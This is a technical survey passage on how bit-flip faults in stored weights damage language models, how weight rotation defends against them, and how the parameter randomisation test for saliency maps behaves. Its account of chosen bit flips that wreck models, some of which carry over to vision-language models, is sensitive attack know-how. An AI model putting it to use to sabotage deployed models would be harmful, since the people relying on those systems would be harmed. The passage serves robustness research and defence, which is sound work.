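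Normalisation layers stop a corrupted value from growing without limit, but they also wipe out nearly everything else in a token's list of numbers. In Llama and Qwen models, such a layer divides the list by its root mean square. If one entry M is far larger than the others in a list of length d, the root mean square is about M/√d, so that entry becomes roughly √d and the others shrink to almost nothing. With 4,096 entries, a value of 10³⁰ becomes 64. Because each block adds to the list instead of replacing it, the huge value remains, and every later normalisation layer repeats the damage. The model can still draw on other tokens when only one is affected, but a corrupted weight can affect all of them.

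Which layers matter most may depend on the kind of fault. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in computed values as the model produced its first answer token. On a set of school science questions, Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 32 blocks, scored between 81.26% and 82.21% when the fault hit any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% when it hit one of the last three. A late error leaves the model few layers in which to correct it. Corrupted weights may well behave differently, because an error in an early weight disturbs every token and can spread through all the later layers. Three bits described below, each known to ruin a language model when flipped alone, are all near the input.

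In all three of their models, the most fragile layer in the last block was the one that compresses the feed-forward part's long internal list back to normal length. Faults there cut Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.00% to 76.78%. Huang and colleagues explain this by saying that compressing the list concentrates errors, while lengthening it dilutes them. The layer may also be fragile because it writes directly into the token's list. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because it compared existing layers rather than varying the length alone.

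### What average accuracy hides

Sun, Coalson and colleagues tested three general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, along with several specialised ones. Five of their nine datasets were multiple-choice tests. The other four required the models to write solutions to school mathematics problems, translations, summaries, or answers to questions about a passage. To simulate a memory fault, they flipped two random bits in one randomly chosen weight of a linear layer, ran the model on one input, and restored the weight. They used two flips because the error-correcting memory in modern graphics cards repairs single flips. They injected more than 13 million faults.

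Averaged over all tasks and fault types, including faults in calculations, performance fell by only 2.28% of its original level. The average loss was 1.65% on multiple-choice tests and 3.2% on tasks that required writing. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest loss, 13.09% of its accuracy on the mathematics problems when its weights were corrupted. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% on the same problems.

The difference comes largely from how the tests work. In a multiple-choice test, the software compares the scores the model gives each option and picks the highest. A fault can shift all the scores and still leave the right option ahead. When a model writes text instead, each token becomes part of the input for the next one. In one example, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step of a calculation, which made the final answer wrong. Step-by-step solutions were still safer than bare answers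 to the same problems, because the model sometimes recovered before the end.

Sun, Coalson and colleagues also read the faulty mathematics answers and separated subtle mistakes from distorted outputs, such as endless repetition or meaningless tokens. Memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, while faults in calculations distorted about 1%. The larger figure is close to 12.5%, the chance that two random flips in a 16-bit weight hit the top exponent bit. Most of the distorted outputs came from faults whose highest flipped bit was one of the top two, and none came from faults confined to the fraction bits. About seven in eight memory faults therefore seem to have had almost no effect, while the eighth often garbled the text. Falcon3-7B produced fewer distorted outputs than Qwen2.5-7B, so some hits to the top exponent bit must not have distorted its output.

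The damage was uneven, although an average loss of 2.28% suggests slight harm to every answer. On the mathematics problems, accuracy did reveal the damage, falling about as often as the text broke down. Researchers miss the damage when they average over many tasks or test a model only on multiple-choice questions.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models: Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights), a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek chat model, and Google's Gemma-7B. They stored the weights as 16-bit floats, normally flipped one random bit per run, and tested the models on 13 benchmarks covering reasoning, languages other than English, mathematics and programming. Phi's average accuracy across the benchmarks was 65.54% without faults, 63.97% with one bit flipped in a weight, and 61.92% with two bits flipped in the same weight.

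They conclude that double flips are more likely to push a weight into a pattern from which the model cannot recover. But much of the difference would arise without this effect, because two random flips are twice as likely as one to hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight (a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/16). If that bit caused all the harm, the loss should double from 1.57 points to 3.14. The actual loss was 3.62, which leaves only 0.48 points for any additional effect of the second flip. On the same assumption, Phi lost about 25 points on average for each hit on the top exponent bit and none for the other flips.

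The timing of the fault also matters. A language model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, then writes its answer one token at a time. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Phi solved 54.27% of the tasks without faults, 50.61% when the weight was already corrupted while the model processed the prompt, and 53.42% when the fault struck at a random point during writing. On multiple-choice questions, faults during writing made practically no difference because the first token had already determined the answer. A flipped bit that stays in memory affects every later prompt from the beginning, so the results for faults during prompt processing are more relevant to corrupted weights.

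The two studies reached different results on mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many parallel feed-forward parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so a fault in an unused expert does no harm. Huang and colleagues found that a corrupted weight lowered the score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.66 points on the science questions, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary version. Sun, Coalson and colleagues found a mixture model slightly more fragile than its ordinary counterpart on multiple-choice tests and more robust on writing tasks. Their model was different and smaller, and it sends each token to two of its eight experts. A faulty expert can then affect a quarter of the tokens directly, and its errors can change which experts later blocks select.

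The router, the small layer that selects the experts, is a weak point in both studies. When Sun, Coalson and colleagues corrupted only router weights during translation, the selection changed in 78.6% of the runs, and in 47.4% of those at least one word or word fragment of the translation changed, but the translation score fell by only 2.1%. Random faults also rarely hit the router in the larger Phi model, because it holds less than 0.1% of the model's weights.

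Sun, Coalson and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and found that performance fell by about the same amount in all of them. But they gave each model only one fault per run, whatever its size. At a fixed bit error rate, a model with twenty times as many weights would have about twenty times as many flips.

### Rare collapse

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, fixed the bit error rate instead of the number of flips. They stored the linear-layer weights as 8-bit integers, flipped each bit with probability 0.0003, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 25 is equivalent to a uniform choice among 25 tokens. OPT-125M, a small language model from 2022, has a perplexity of about 25 when intact. In 26 of 500 random trials (5.2%), its perplexity rose above 100, Liu and Chen's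 threshold for collapse.

The linear layers of OPT-125M contain about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity still stayed below 100 in the other 474 trials. In an initial set of 100 trials, perplexity stayed near 30 in most, but reached 1,808 in one of the few failures. Few results fell in between, so an average over all trials is not typical of either group.

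The first version of the paper, from March 2026, describes the collapse rate as the probability that a single random flip makes the model unusable. At this error rate, the collapse rate is the probability that a whole trial does so, and the risk from a single flip is far smaller. If one fatal bit causes each collapse and fatal bits act independently, a 5.2% collapse rate implies around 180 fatal bits among the 680 million. A single random flip would then have about a one in four million chance of ruining the model.

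Liu and Chen took two of the worst collapses and narrowed down the flips in each until one responsible bit remained. The two bits were different, but both belonged to weights that multiply the same input channel. That channel carried values of about 6, while the others in the layer typically stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Such channels, called activation outliers, are common in transformers.

Changing a weight by Δ moves the layer's output by x_ij Δ, so the same bit flip causes a larger error on a channel with a larger value. With the scale factor of 0.01 used earlier, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes the weight by 1.28. This moves the output by 0.26 on a channel with a value of 0.2 and by 7.7, about 30 times as much, on the outlier channel. The larger error occurs for every token on which the outlier channel is active.

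Liu and Chen then confirmed that a single flipped bit can cause a collapse. Flipping one bit in an otherwise intact model raised perplexity from 25.17 to about 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.18 to about 21,800 in Llama-2-7B, and from 6.13 to about 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. The affected weight multiplied the channel with the highest peak value in its layer in the two larger models, and the channel with the second-highest in OPT-125M. These three cases do not show that every fatal bit lies on an outlier channel, and some of the 26 collapses may have come from several moderate errors adding up.

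The number of flips explains why these results differ from those of Sun, Coalson and colleagues, who found that 4-bit and 8-bit integer versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all of their accuracy. At an error rate of 0.0003, each of Liu and Chen's trials flips nearly 16 million bits in this model's 6.5 billion linear-layer weights. On the same assumptions as before, a collapse rate of about 3% means that roughly one bit in 500 million is fatal. An experiment that flips two bits at a time would almost never hit a fatal bit, even over 100,000 runs, so it would correctly show that a typical flip is harmless but miss the collapse.

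An error rate of 0.0003 is also very high for ordinary memory, though more plausible for chips that run below their safe voltage, like those discussed earlier. For a server with error-correcting memory, the figures show that integer models have fatal bits, but not how often a fault would hit one.

### Spreading outliers by rotation

If outlier channels make some weights dangerous, a model can be made safer by spreading the outliers over many channels. Liu and Chen do this without retraining. They use an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The output of a linear layer can then be written as

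Y = XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The model stores the rotated weights QᵀW instead of W and rotates its inputs before multiplying. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the output unchanged. But a fault has a different effect, because the corrupted weight now multiplies a rotated input.

In the first version of the method, each outlier channel k gets its own reflection, H = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is the unit vector pointing from (1/√d, …, 1/√d) to the vector that is 1 at position k and 0 elsewhere. The reflection swaps these two vectors, so a value of 6 on one of OPT-125M's 768 channels becomes 6/√768, or about 0.22, on all of them. The flip that moved the output by 7.7 now moves it by 0.28.

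The table gives results from the first version of the paper for 2,000 random trials per model at an error rate of 0.0003.

| Model | Collapse rate, unprotected | Collapse rate, rotated | Worst perplexity, unprotected | Worst perplexity, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 5.35% | 0.10% | 7,616 | 296 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 0.00% | 237 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.15% | 0.00% | 280,000 | 6.8 |

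The current version of the paper reports a very similar fall in the collapse rate of Qwen2.5-7B, from 3.4% to 0.0% in 1,000 trials, although zero collapses in 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In the first version, the unprotected Qwen2.5-7B had an average perplexity of 375, and the worst trial alone contributed 140 of that.

Rotation replaces a rare, very large error with many small ones, but it does not reduce the total amount of error. If random faults change the stored weights by the same typical amount before and after rotation, the average squared error in an output is proportional to the squared length of the input list, which rotation leaves unchanged. Rotation therefore helps a network that still works with small errors but fails with large ones. Because the total error is not reduced, the rotated OPT-125M still had an average perplexity of 35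 under attack, compared with its normal 25.

The current version refines the method by sorting the channels by peak value and mixing the most extreme ones most thoroughly. To test whether the sorting matters, Liu and Chen compared it with a version that did the same amount of mixing but assigned the channels at random. After 100 deliberately chosen flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 with sorting and about 181,000 with random assignment. This is stronger evidence for the role of outliers than the three traced bits, because the experiment changed only which channels received the most mixing.

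However, the new method protected the models against purely random flips only as well as QuaRot, an older technique that rotates all channels to make low-precision storage more accurate. The benefit therefore comes from rotation in general, and some models that developers have rotated for efficiency may already have it. The new method is faster, adding 5% to 14% to the time four test models took to process a prompt, compared with 14% to 68% for QuaRot.

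Neither method protects the whole model. Normalisation layers multiply each channel by its own learned factor, and a rotation that mixes the channels would change the result, so their weights are not rotated. The experiments also injected no faults into the normalisation weights, the word embeddings or the scale factors of the integer weights, all of which would be exposed to faults in a real memory. They are a small part of the model, but a corrupted scale factor changes many weights at once, so the true collapse rate could be higher than the rate in the table.

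### Chosen flips and physical faults

Flipping a few chosen bits can do much more damage than flipping many random ones. Galil and colleagues found that 100,000 random sign flips had no consistent effect on many image classifiers, but two chosen sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0%. The two flips were in different experts of this mixture-of-experts model. Unused experts make random faults less harmful, but they did not protect the model from this attack.

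Flips chosen for one model can also carry over to another. Developers often build vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on published language models. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took bits that five existing methods had selected in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Each method supplied 64 bits per language model. They flipped each bit on its own, first in the language model and then at the same position in three vision-language models built on it.

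The effects ranged from almost none to severe failure. In the most damaging set for Llama-2-7B, only one of the 64 flips reduced the language model's accuracy by at least half, but all 64 did so in the vision-language models. Part of this difference may come from the tests, because the language model only had to choose among four options, while the vision-language models had to write an answer. In the most damaging set for Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 flips had this effect in the language model, and 62 or 63 did in the models built on it.

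Gemma-2-2B was much harder to damage. In four of the five sets, no flip reduced its accuracy by as much as a tenth, while the fifth set had three flips that each reduced it by half or more. Wang, Larson and colleagues suspect that differences in activation outliers are part of the reason, but did not test this. The bits selected by the data-free method of Galil and colleagues also did little when flipped one at a time. Of 192 such flips in the three language models, one halved accuracy and the other 191 each reduced it by less than a tenth. Bits selected as critical are therefore often harmless on their own, and the result for Qwen3 does not mean that any two well-chosen flips will destroy any model.

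Accuracy was again an incomplete measure of damage. Some flips made a model give the same output, such as a line break or the letter A, to more than half of all questions. For at least 14 of the 64 bits in one Llama-2-7B set, this happened even though accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Other flips halved accuracy without making any single output dominant. Checking only accuracy, or only for repeated answers, could therefore miss some of the damage.

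The rotation defence also helps against chosen flips, at least those selected by one standard method. After 100 such flips, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.5% of questions from four subject areas correctly, close to its normal level. With QuaRot, it answered 71.25% correctly. Liu and Chen had to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits after rotation, depending on the model, to reproduce the effect of one fatal bit. In the first version of the paper, they took such counts as evidence that the attack is physically impossible. In the current version, they state that the counts are not a lower limit for all attacks, since an attacker could look for a different weakness in the rotated weights.

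All the language-model and vision-language results above come from simulated faults, in which software edits the weights. Physical faults can do more than produce wrong text. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in the computer controlling a robot arm made the arm lunge at a person's hand.

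## What happens to explanation maps when layers are randomised

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter randomisation test, which replaces a network's weights with random values and checks whether a method's explanation maps change. The test corrupts weights to evaluate the explanation method, rather than to attack the network or simulate a fault. It does far more damage than most of the experiments described so far, because re-initialising even one layer can reduce a network's accuracy to chance.

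### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Compute the explanation map for an input with the trained network.
2. Re-initialise one or more layers, leaving the architecture unchanged.
3. Compute the map for the same input again, using the same explanation method.
4. Score the similarity of the two maps, and average the score over many inputs.

Cascading randomisation produces a curve of how similarity falls as layers are randomised from the output towards the input. Independent randomisation gives each layer a separate score, showing which layers the map draws information from.

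A method whose maps stay the same when layers are randomised can't help anyone find a fault in the weights. A changed map shows only that the method depends on the weights, not that the explanation is correct. Researchers disagree about how much an unchanged map proves.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They re-initialised it in 17 stages, replacing the filters, biases and normalisation values of each block. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The convolutional network had reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, and the fully connected one 98.7%. Drawing the new weights from a uniform distribution instead of a truncated normal one made no difference to the results.

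### Scoring the similarity of two maps

Judging maps by eye is risky. Adebayo and colleagues show that an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network or training data, produces pictures much like several explanation maps. They therefore compared maps using four numerical scores, each of which is 1 when the maps are identical.

Spearman rank correlation with signs ranks the pixels in each of two maps by their signed scores, from lowest to highest, and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A pixel that counted strongly for the prediction in one map and strongly against it in the other lowers this correlation.

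Spearman rank correlation with absolute values drops the signs before ranking, so it measures only how closely the two maps agree on which pixels are important, regardless of whether those pixels count for or against the prediction.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the maps in small windows, here five pixels wide. For windows a and b it is

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂))

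where μ is the mean of a window, σ² its variance, σ_ab the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Where both maps are nearly blank, the constants dominate and the score is close to 1, so two maps with large blank areas can score well even if their highlights differ.

The fourth score compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where the gradients are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of the loss. The method divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates the records from the two maps. In its usual form, it treats a change from dark to light the same as one from light to dark, so comparing a map with a copy that has every sign reversed gives a score of 1.

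Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both suit natural photographs. To find out what unrelated maps would score, they compared real maps for 50 images with random noise, and noise with other noise. Nearly every score was within 0.005 of zero, and the largest was 0.078, for HOG. The noise filled the whole picture, so these scores give no baseline for maps that are mostly blank.

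### What happened to each method

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed as the randomisation proceeded, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Grad-CAM's result depends on which score is used, though. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed among the highest of all methods, alongside two methods that failed, possibly because its maps are smooth and have large blank areas.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Adebayo and colleagues report that the two methods' maps did not change on any network, however much of it they randomised. One Inception v4 network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same when every weight was random.

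A programming error exaggerated this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues kept the maps of both methods identical when the early layers were randomised. Their own experiments still show that Guided Backpropagation maps stay the same after the last layer of VGG-16, an older image classifier, is replaced. The failure is therefore real for the later layers, but the claim that the maps do not change at all is too strong. The same bug may also have affected the X-ray example.

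On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps after several blocks had been randomised. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed fairly high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still highlighted the bird, but they no longer matched the original maps on which parts of it counted for or against the prediction.

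The verdict on the plain gradient changed between two versions of the work. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used 200 test images per dataset. They found that the gradient's rank correlation fell at first but then held up well through the middle blocks of Inception v3, and concluded that random and trained networks give similar explanations. The later paper, which reports rank correlations both with and without signs, lists the gradient among the methods that pass its tests.

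### How the input shows through a product

Gradient times input gives a pixel with the value zero a score of zero, whatever the weights are. For example, suppose the four-pixel image x = (0, 0, 1, 1) has the gradient (3, −1, 2, 1) before randomisation and (1, 4, −1, 2) afterwards.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map before | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Map after | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
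| Ranks before, with or without signs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ranks after, absolute values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Ranks after, with signs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |

Tied pixels share the average of their ranks. With absolute values, the correlation between the two maps is 3.5/4.5 = 0.78, which suggests that the explanation largely survived. With signs, it is −1.5/4.5 = −0.33. The high score comes entirely from the two blank pixels, since the rank correlation between the gradients themselves is −0.89 with absolute values and −0.80 with signs.

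The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose that a share z of a large image's pixels is zero, that the other pixels all have the same value, and that the two gradients are independent random noise. The expected rank correlation with absolute values is then about

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

This gives 0.86 if half the image is blank and 0.98 if 80% of it is, as in a typical handwritten digit. When signs are kept, the expected correlation is zero however much of the image is blank. Adebayo and colleagues showed the same effect experimentally by multiplying images by random vectors in place of gradients. The structure of the input dominated the result, especially in images with many zeros.

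Integrated Gradients has the same weakness because it also includes the input as a factor. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this factor's effect on an Inception network by computing the maps with and without it. From the third stage of the cascade onwards, the maps without the factor looked random, while those with it still resembled the image. Removing the factor cut the SSIM by almost half. The rank correlation with signs fell to about zero in both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised, so the factor preserved the map's appearance but not its signs.

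Some of the change in Integrated Gradients may be numerical error. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points, which works poorly if the gradient changes sharply between them. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, which is how badly a map predicts changes in the network's output. It rose from 2.8 in the trained network to over 12 million at the worst stage of randomisation. They suspect that randomisation made the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Replacing the network's ReLUs with a smooth function lowered infidelity considerably. Larger outputs could also explain part of the rise.

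### Why an untrained network can still draw edges

A network's architecture affects its explanation maps even when the weights are random. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter across the image, so each value in an early layer depends only on a small patch, and neighbouring patches give related values. These random features carry a lot of information. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple linear classifier, trained on features from a random three-layer convolutional network, misclassified only 2% of MNIST digits.

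They worked out the consequence for a network with one 3×3 filter w, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the results. Let a be 1 at each position where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl

with k and l running from −1 to 1. The weights are the same at every pixel, so the gradient varies only with the pattern of ones and zeros in the 3×3 neighbourhood. In an evenly coloured region this pattern is the same everywhere and the map is flat. Near an edge the pattern changes, and a line appears in the map. A different random filter changes the values, but many of the lines stay where they were because the edges in the image have not moved.

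The workshop paper generalises this by splitting a network into lower layers g and upper layers f, so that the output is f(g(x)), and conjecturing that the maps depend mainly on g. The conjecture fits Guided Backpropagation well but the plain gradient less well, since gradient maps from deep random networks look like noise. The single-filter calculation does not explain why depth makes such a difference.

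### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why Guided Backpropagation produces clear pictures even when the network's weights are random. They analysed a network with one layer of N random convolutional filters, a ReLU, and a random output layer.

Consider a single image patch y. A filter w is active on this patch only if wᵀy, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is positive. The random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all lie in the half of the space that faces y. When many of them are averaged, the parts at right angles to y cancel out, and what remains points in the direction of y:

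average of w over all filters, counting inactive ones as zero = (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

Here c is the standard deviation of the random weights. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight v in the output layer. Guided Backpropagation discards the filters with negative v, so all the remaining filters have positive weights and their sum points towards the patch. Repeating this for all patches approximately rebuilds the image. The result does not depend on the class being explained, because the output weights are equally random for every class.

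The ordinary gradient keeps both positive and negative values. With random weights, these are equally common, so their contributions cancel and leave only noise. Discarding the negative values therefore both sharpens the map and makes it independent of the prediction.

The averaging needs more filters to work well as the patch gets larger. For filters with 3×3×3 = 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that a few thousand at most are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected network takes the whole image as input, so a good reconstruction would need far more units. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognisable picture of a cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64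 filters.

In a trained network, the filters no longer point in all directions. Many early ones respond to edges, so the network ignores patches without edges, and Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Nie and colleagues tested which layers do this filtering by re-initialising parts of a trained VGG-16. When only the final dense layers were random, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. Re-initialising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, re-initialising only a middle one brought back much of the background, and re-initialising only a late one had little visible effect.

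Guided Backpropagation depends on learned weights, but mainly on those of the early convolutional layers, which most classes share. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so it keeps that detail even when the Grad-CAM part changes.

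### How relevance rules lose the last layers

Guided Backpropagation is one of a family of methods that modify the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues tested eight such methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network, and found that only DeepLIFT gave maps that depended properly on the later layers. Several of the other methods fail because of a property of non-negative matrices.

One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-α1β0, passes back only positive contributions, so each layer divides relevance among the units below in non-negative shares. Suppose each layer has two units. The first always passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. An explanation for "cat" might start with all the relevance on the first unit, and one for "dog" with all of it on the second.

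| Layers passed | Share on first unit, "cat" | Share on first unit, "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size. After five layers the two explanations are nearly identical, although they started as opposites. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every starting vector to the same direction. The last layer can then only rescale the map or reverse its sign, and normalising the map removes the scale. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in dense ones because convolutional connections are local.

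In a test on real networks, researchers replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, propagated these back to the input, and compared the results. Their cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except DeepLIFT and the LRP version equivalent to gradient times input, although one unusual setting of LRP converged less strongly on VGG-16. With LRP-α1β0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a small six-layer network. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost indistinguishable.

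The parameter randomisation test divided the methods in the same way. Sixt and colleagues ran it on VGG-16 with 200 ImageNet images and found that maps from the converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 with the original maps even after some convolutional layers had been randomised. To allow for a reversed sign, they compared each map with both the original and its negative and kept the higher score.

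DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the cause. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. Guided Backpropagation needs a different explanation because its backward ReLU makes the calculation non-linear, and for this they cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a common theory for Guided Backpropagation, LRP and a related method called RectGrad that does not require non-negative matrices. It attributes their stability to an alignment that builds up from layer to layer, and implies that the maps change if the new weights destroy this alignment.

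Developers have tried to repair LRP by using different rules in different layers. One mixture applies the rule equivalent to gradient times input to the dense layers and a converging rule to the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that randomisation changed this mixture's maps for VGG-16, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions, while the fine detail within them stayed the same.

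### Object detectors, transformers and text

The original experiments covered only image classifiers. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to object detectors, which locate objects in an image and draw boxes around them. They used three detectors and four explanation methods: Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and a version of each that averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. They scored the changes in the maps by eye on 15 photographs, using six criteria, such as whether the texture changed or the map still looked like the output of an edge detector.

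The scores depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. All four methods got the top score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector. All four got 5 on SSD, which is older. On Faster R-CNN, also older, the Integrated Gradients methods scored 5 and the Guided Backpropagation methods scored 1.

The architecture explains part of this. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to modify, so the method reduces to the ordinary gradient, and its high score there is not evidence for the method itself. On Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM stayed high because the pattern looked similar even when it had moved. The paper also contradicts itself, stating that all the methods pass the test for detectors but concluding that only EfficientDet-D0 gives explanations that pass. The ranking of the detectors is tentative because it is based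 on 15 images and scores assigned by eye.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) reports a cascading test on the Hindered Transformer, an image classifier that the paper introduces. The model keeps image patches largely separate and adds up their individual contributions to get the class score. These contributions form the explanation map. Randomising the final classification layer brought the correlation with the original map below 0.5, and randomising further layers changed it little. The rank correlation used absolute values, so lost signs alone cannot explain the drop. But unrelated maps would score about zero, so maps with a correlation somewhat below 0.5 can still have a fair amount in common. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary vision transformers, which mix information between patches freely and are more accurate. The larger version of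 the Hindered Transformer reached 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for a standard transformer of similar size.

Integrated Gradients gives a clearer result on text than on images, where its maps can keep their look after randomisation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, an early transformer language model, after training it to tell positive from negative sentences. Once they had randomised the top layer, the maps looked arbitrary and their median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero, whether or not the scores were multiplied by the input. The difference from images probably lies in how the maps are made. A text map gives each token one score by adding up the scores for all the numbers that represent it. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in this sum, and the numbers contain no visible outline that could show through.

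More recent work on language models examines the network's internal values instead of maps of the input. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to rewrite these values as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning, and often use another language model to describe the features and score how well the descriptions fit. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the logic of the randomisation test to these scores and reports that they fail to separate trained transformers from random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly tests whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

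This version of the test compares scores rather than maps. Equal scores mean that a high score is no evidence that a feature reflects something the transformer learned, although the two transformers may still contain different features. One possible cause, as with the outline of the bird in Inception v3, is structure in the input. Text is highly structured, with words that recur and words that appear together, and random layers may pass on enough of this structure for an autoencoder to find features that are easy to describe.

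## What the randomisation test can and cannot show

The parameter randomisation test rests on the argument that whatever a network learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when random weights replace them can't contain anything the network learned. The critics discussed here accept this argument but object to how researchers apply it, because real maps rarely stay exactly the same and researchers have to decide how much change is enough. A bad method can pass because its maps are noisy, and a good one can look bad because the randomised network still responds to the same parts of the image.

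### Noise gets an almost perfect score

A method that ignores the network and outputs random noise does about as well on the test as any method can, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Their proof starts from the SSIM formula given earlier, which multiplies two factors for each pair of windows A and B. The first factor compares the windows' means and never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The second, (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), contains the covariance σ_AB, which is zero for unrelated maps. The absolute value of the SSIM is then at most

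C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If both windows have a variance of 0.04, the bound is 0.011. A low similarity counts as a good result and negative covariances are rare, so unrelated maps score about as well as possible. Adebayo and colleagues had already found scores near zero when they compared real maps with noise, but they used the result only as a baseline.

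In the supplement to the 2022 preprint, Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so switching to either score doesn't help. If each map is first scaled to a mean square of 1, the mean squared difference between unrelated maps that average zero is 2. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. Binder and colleagues find this suspicious, but maps that had really changed completely would also give a value close to 2.

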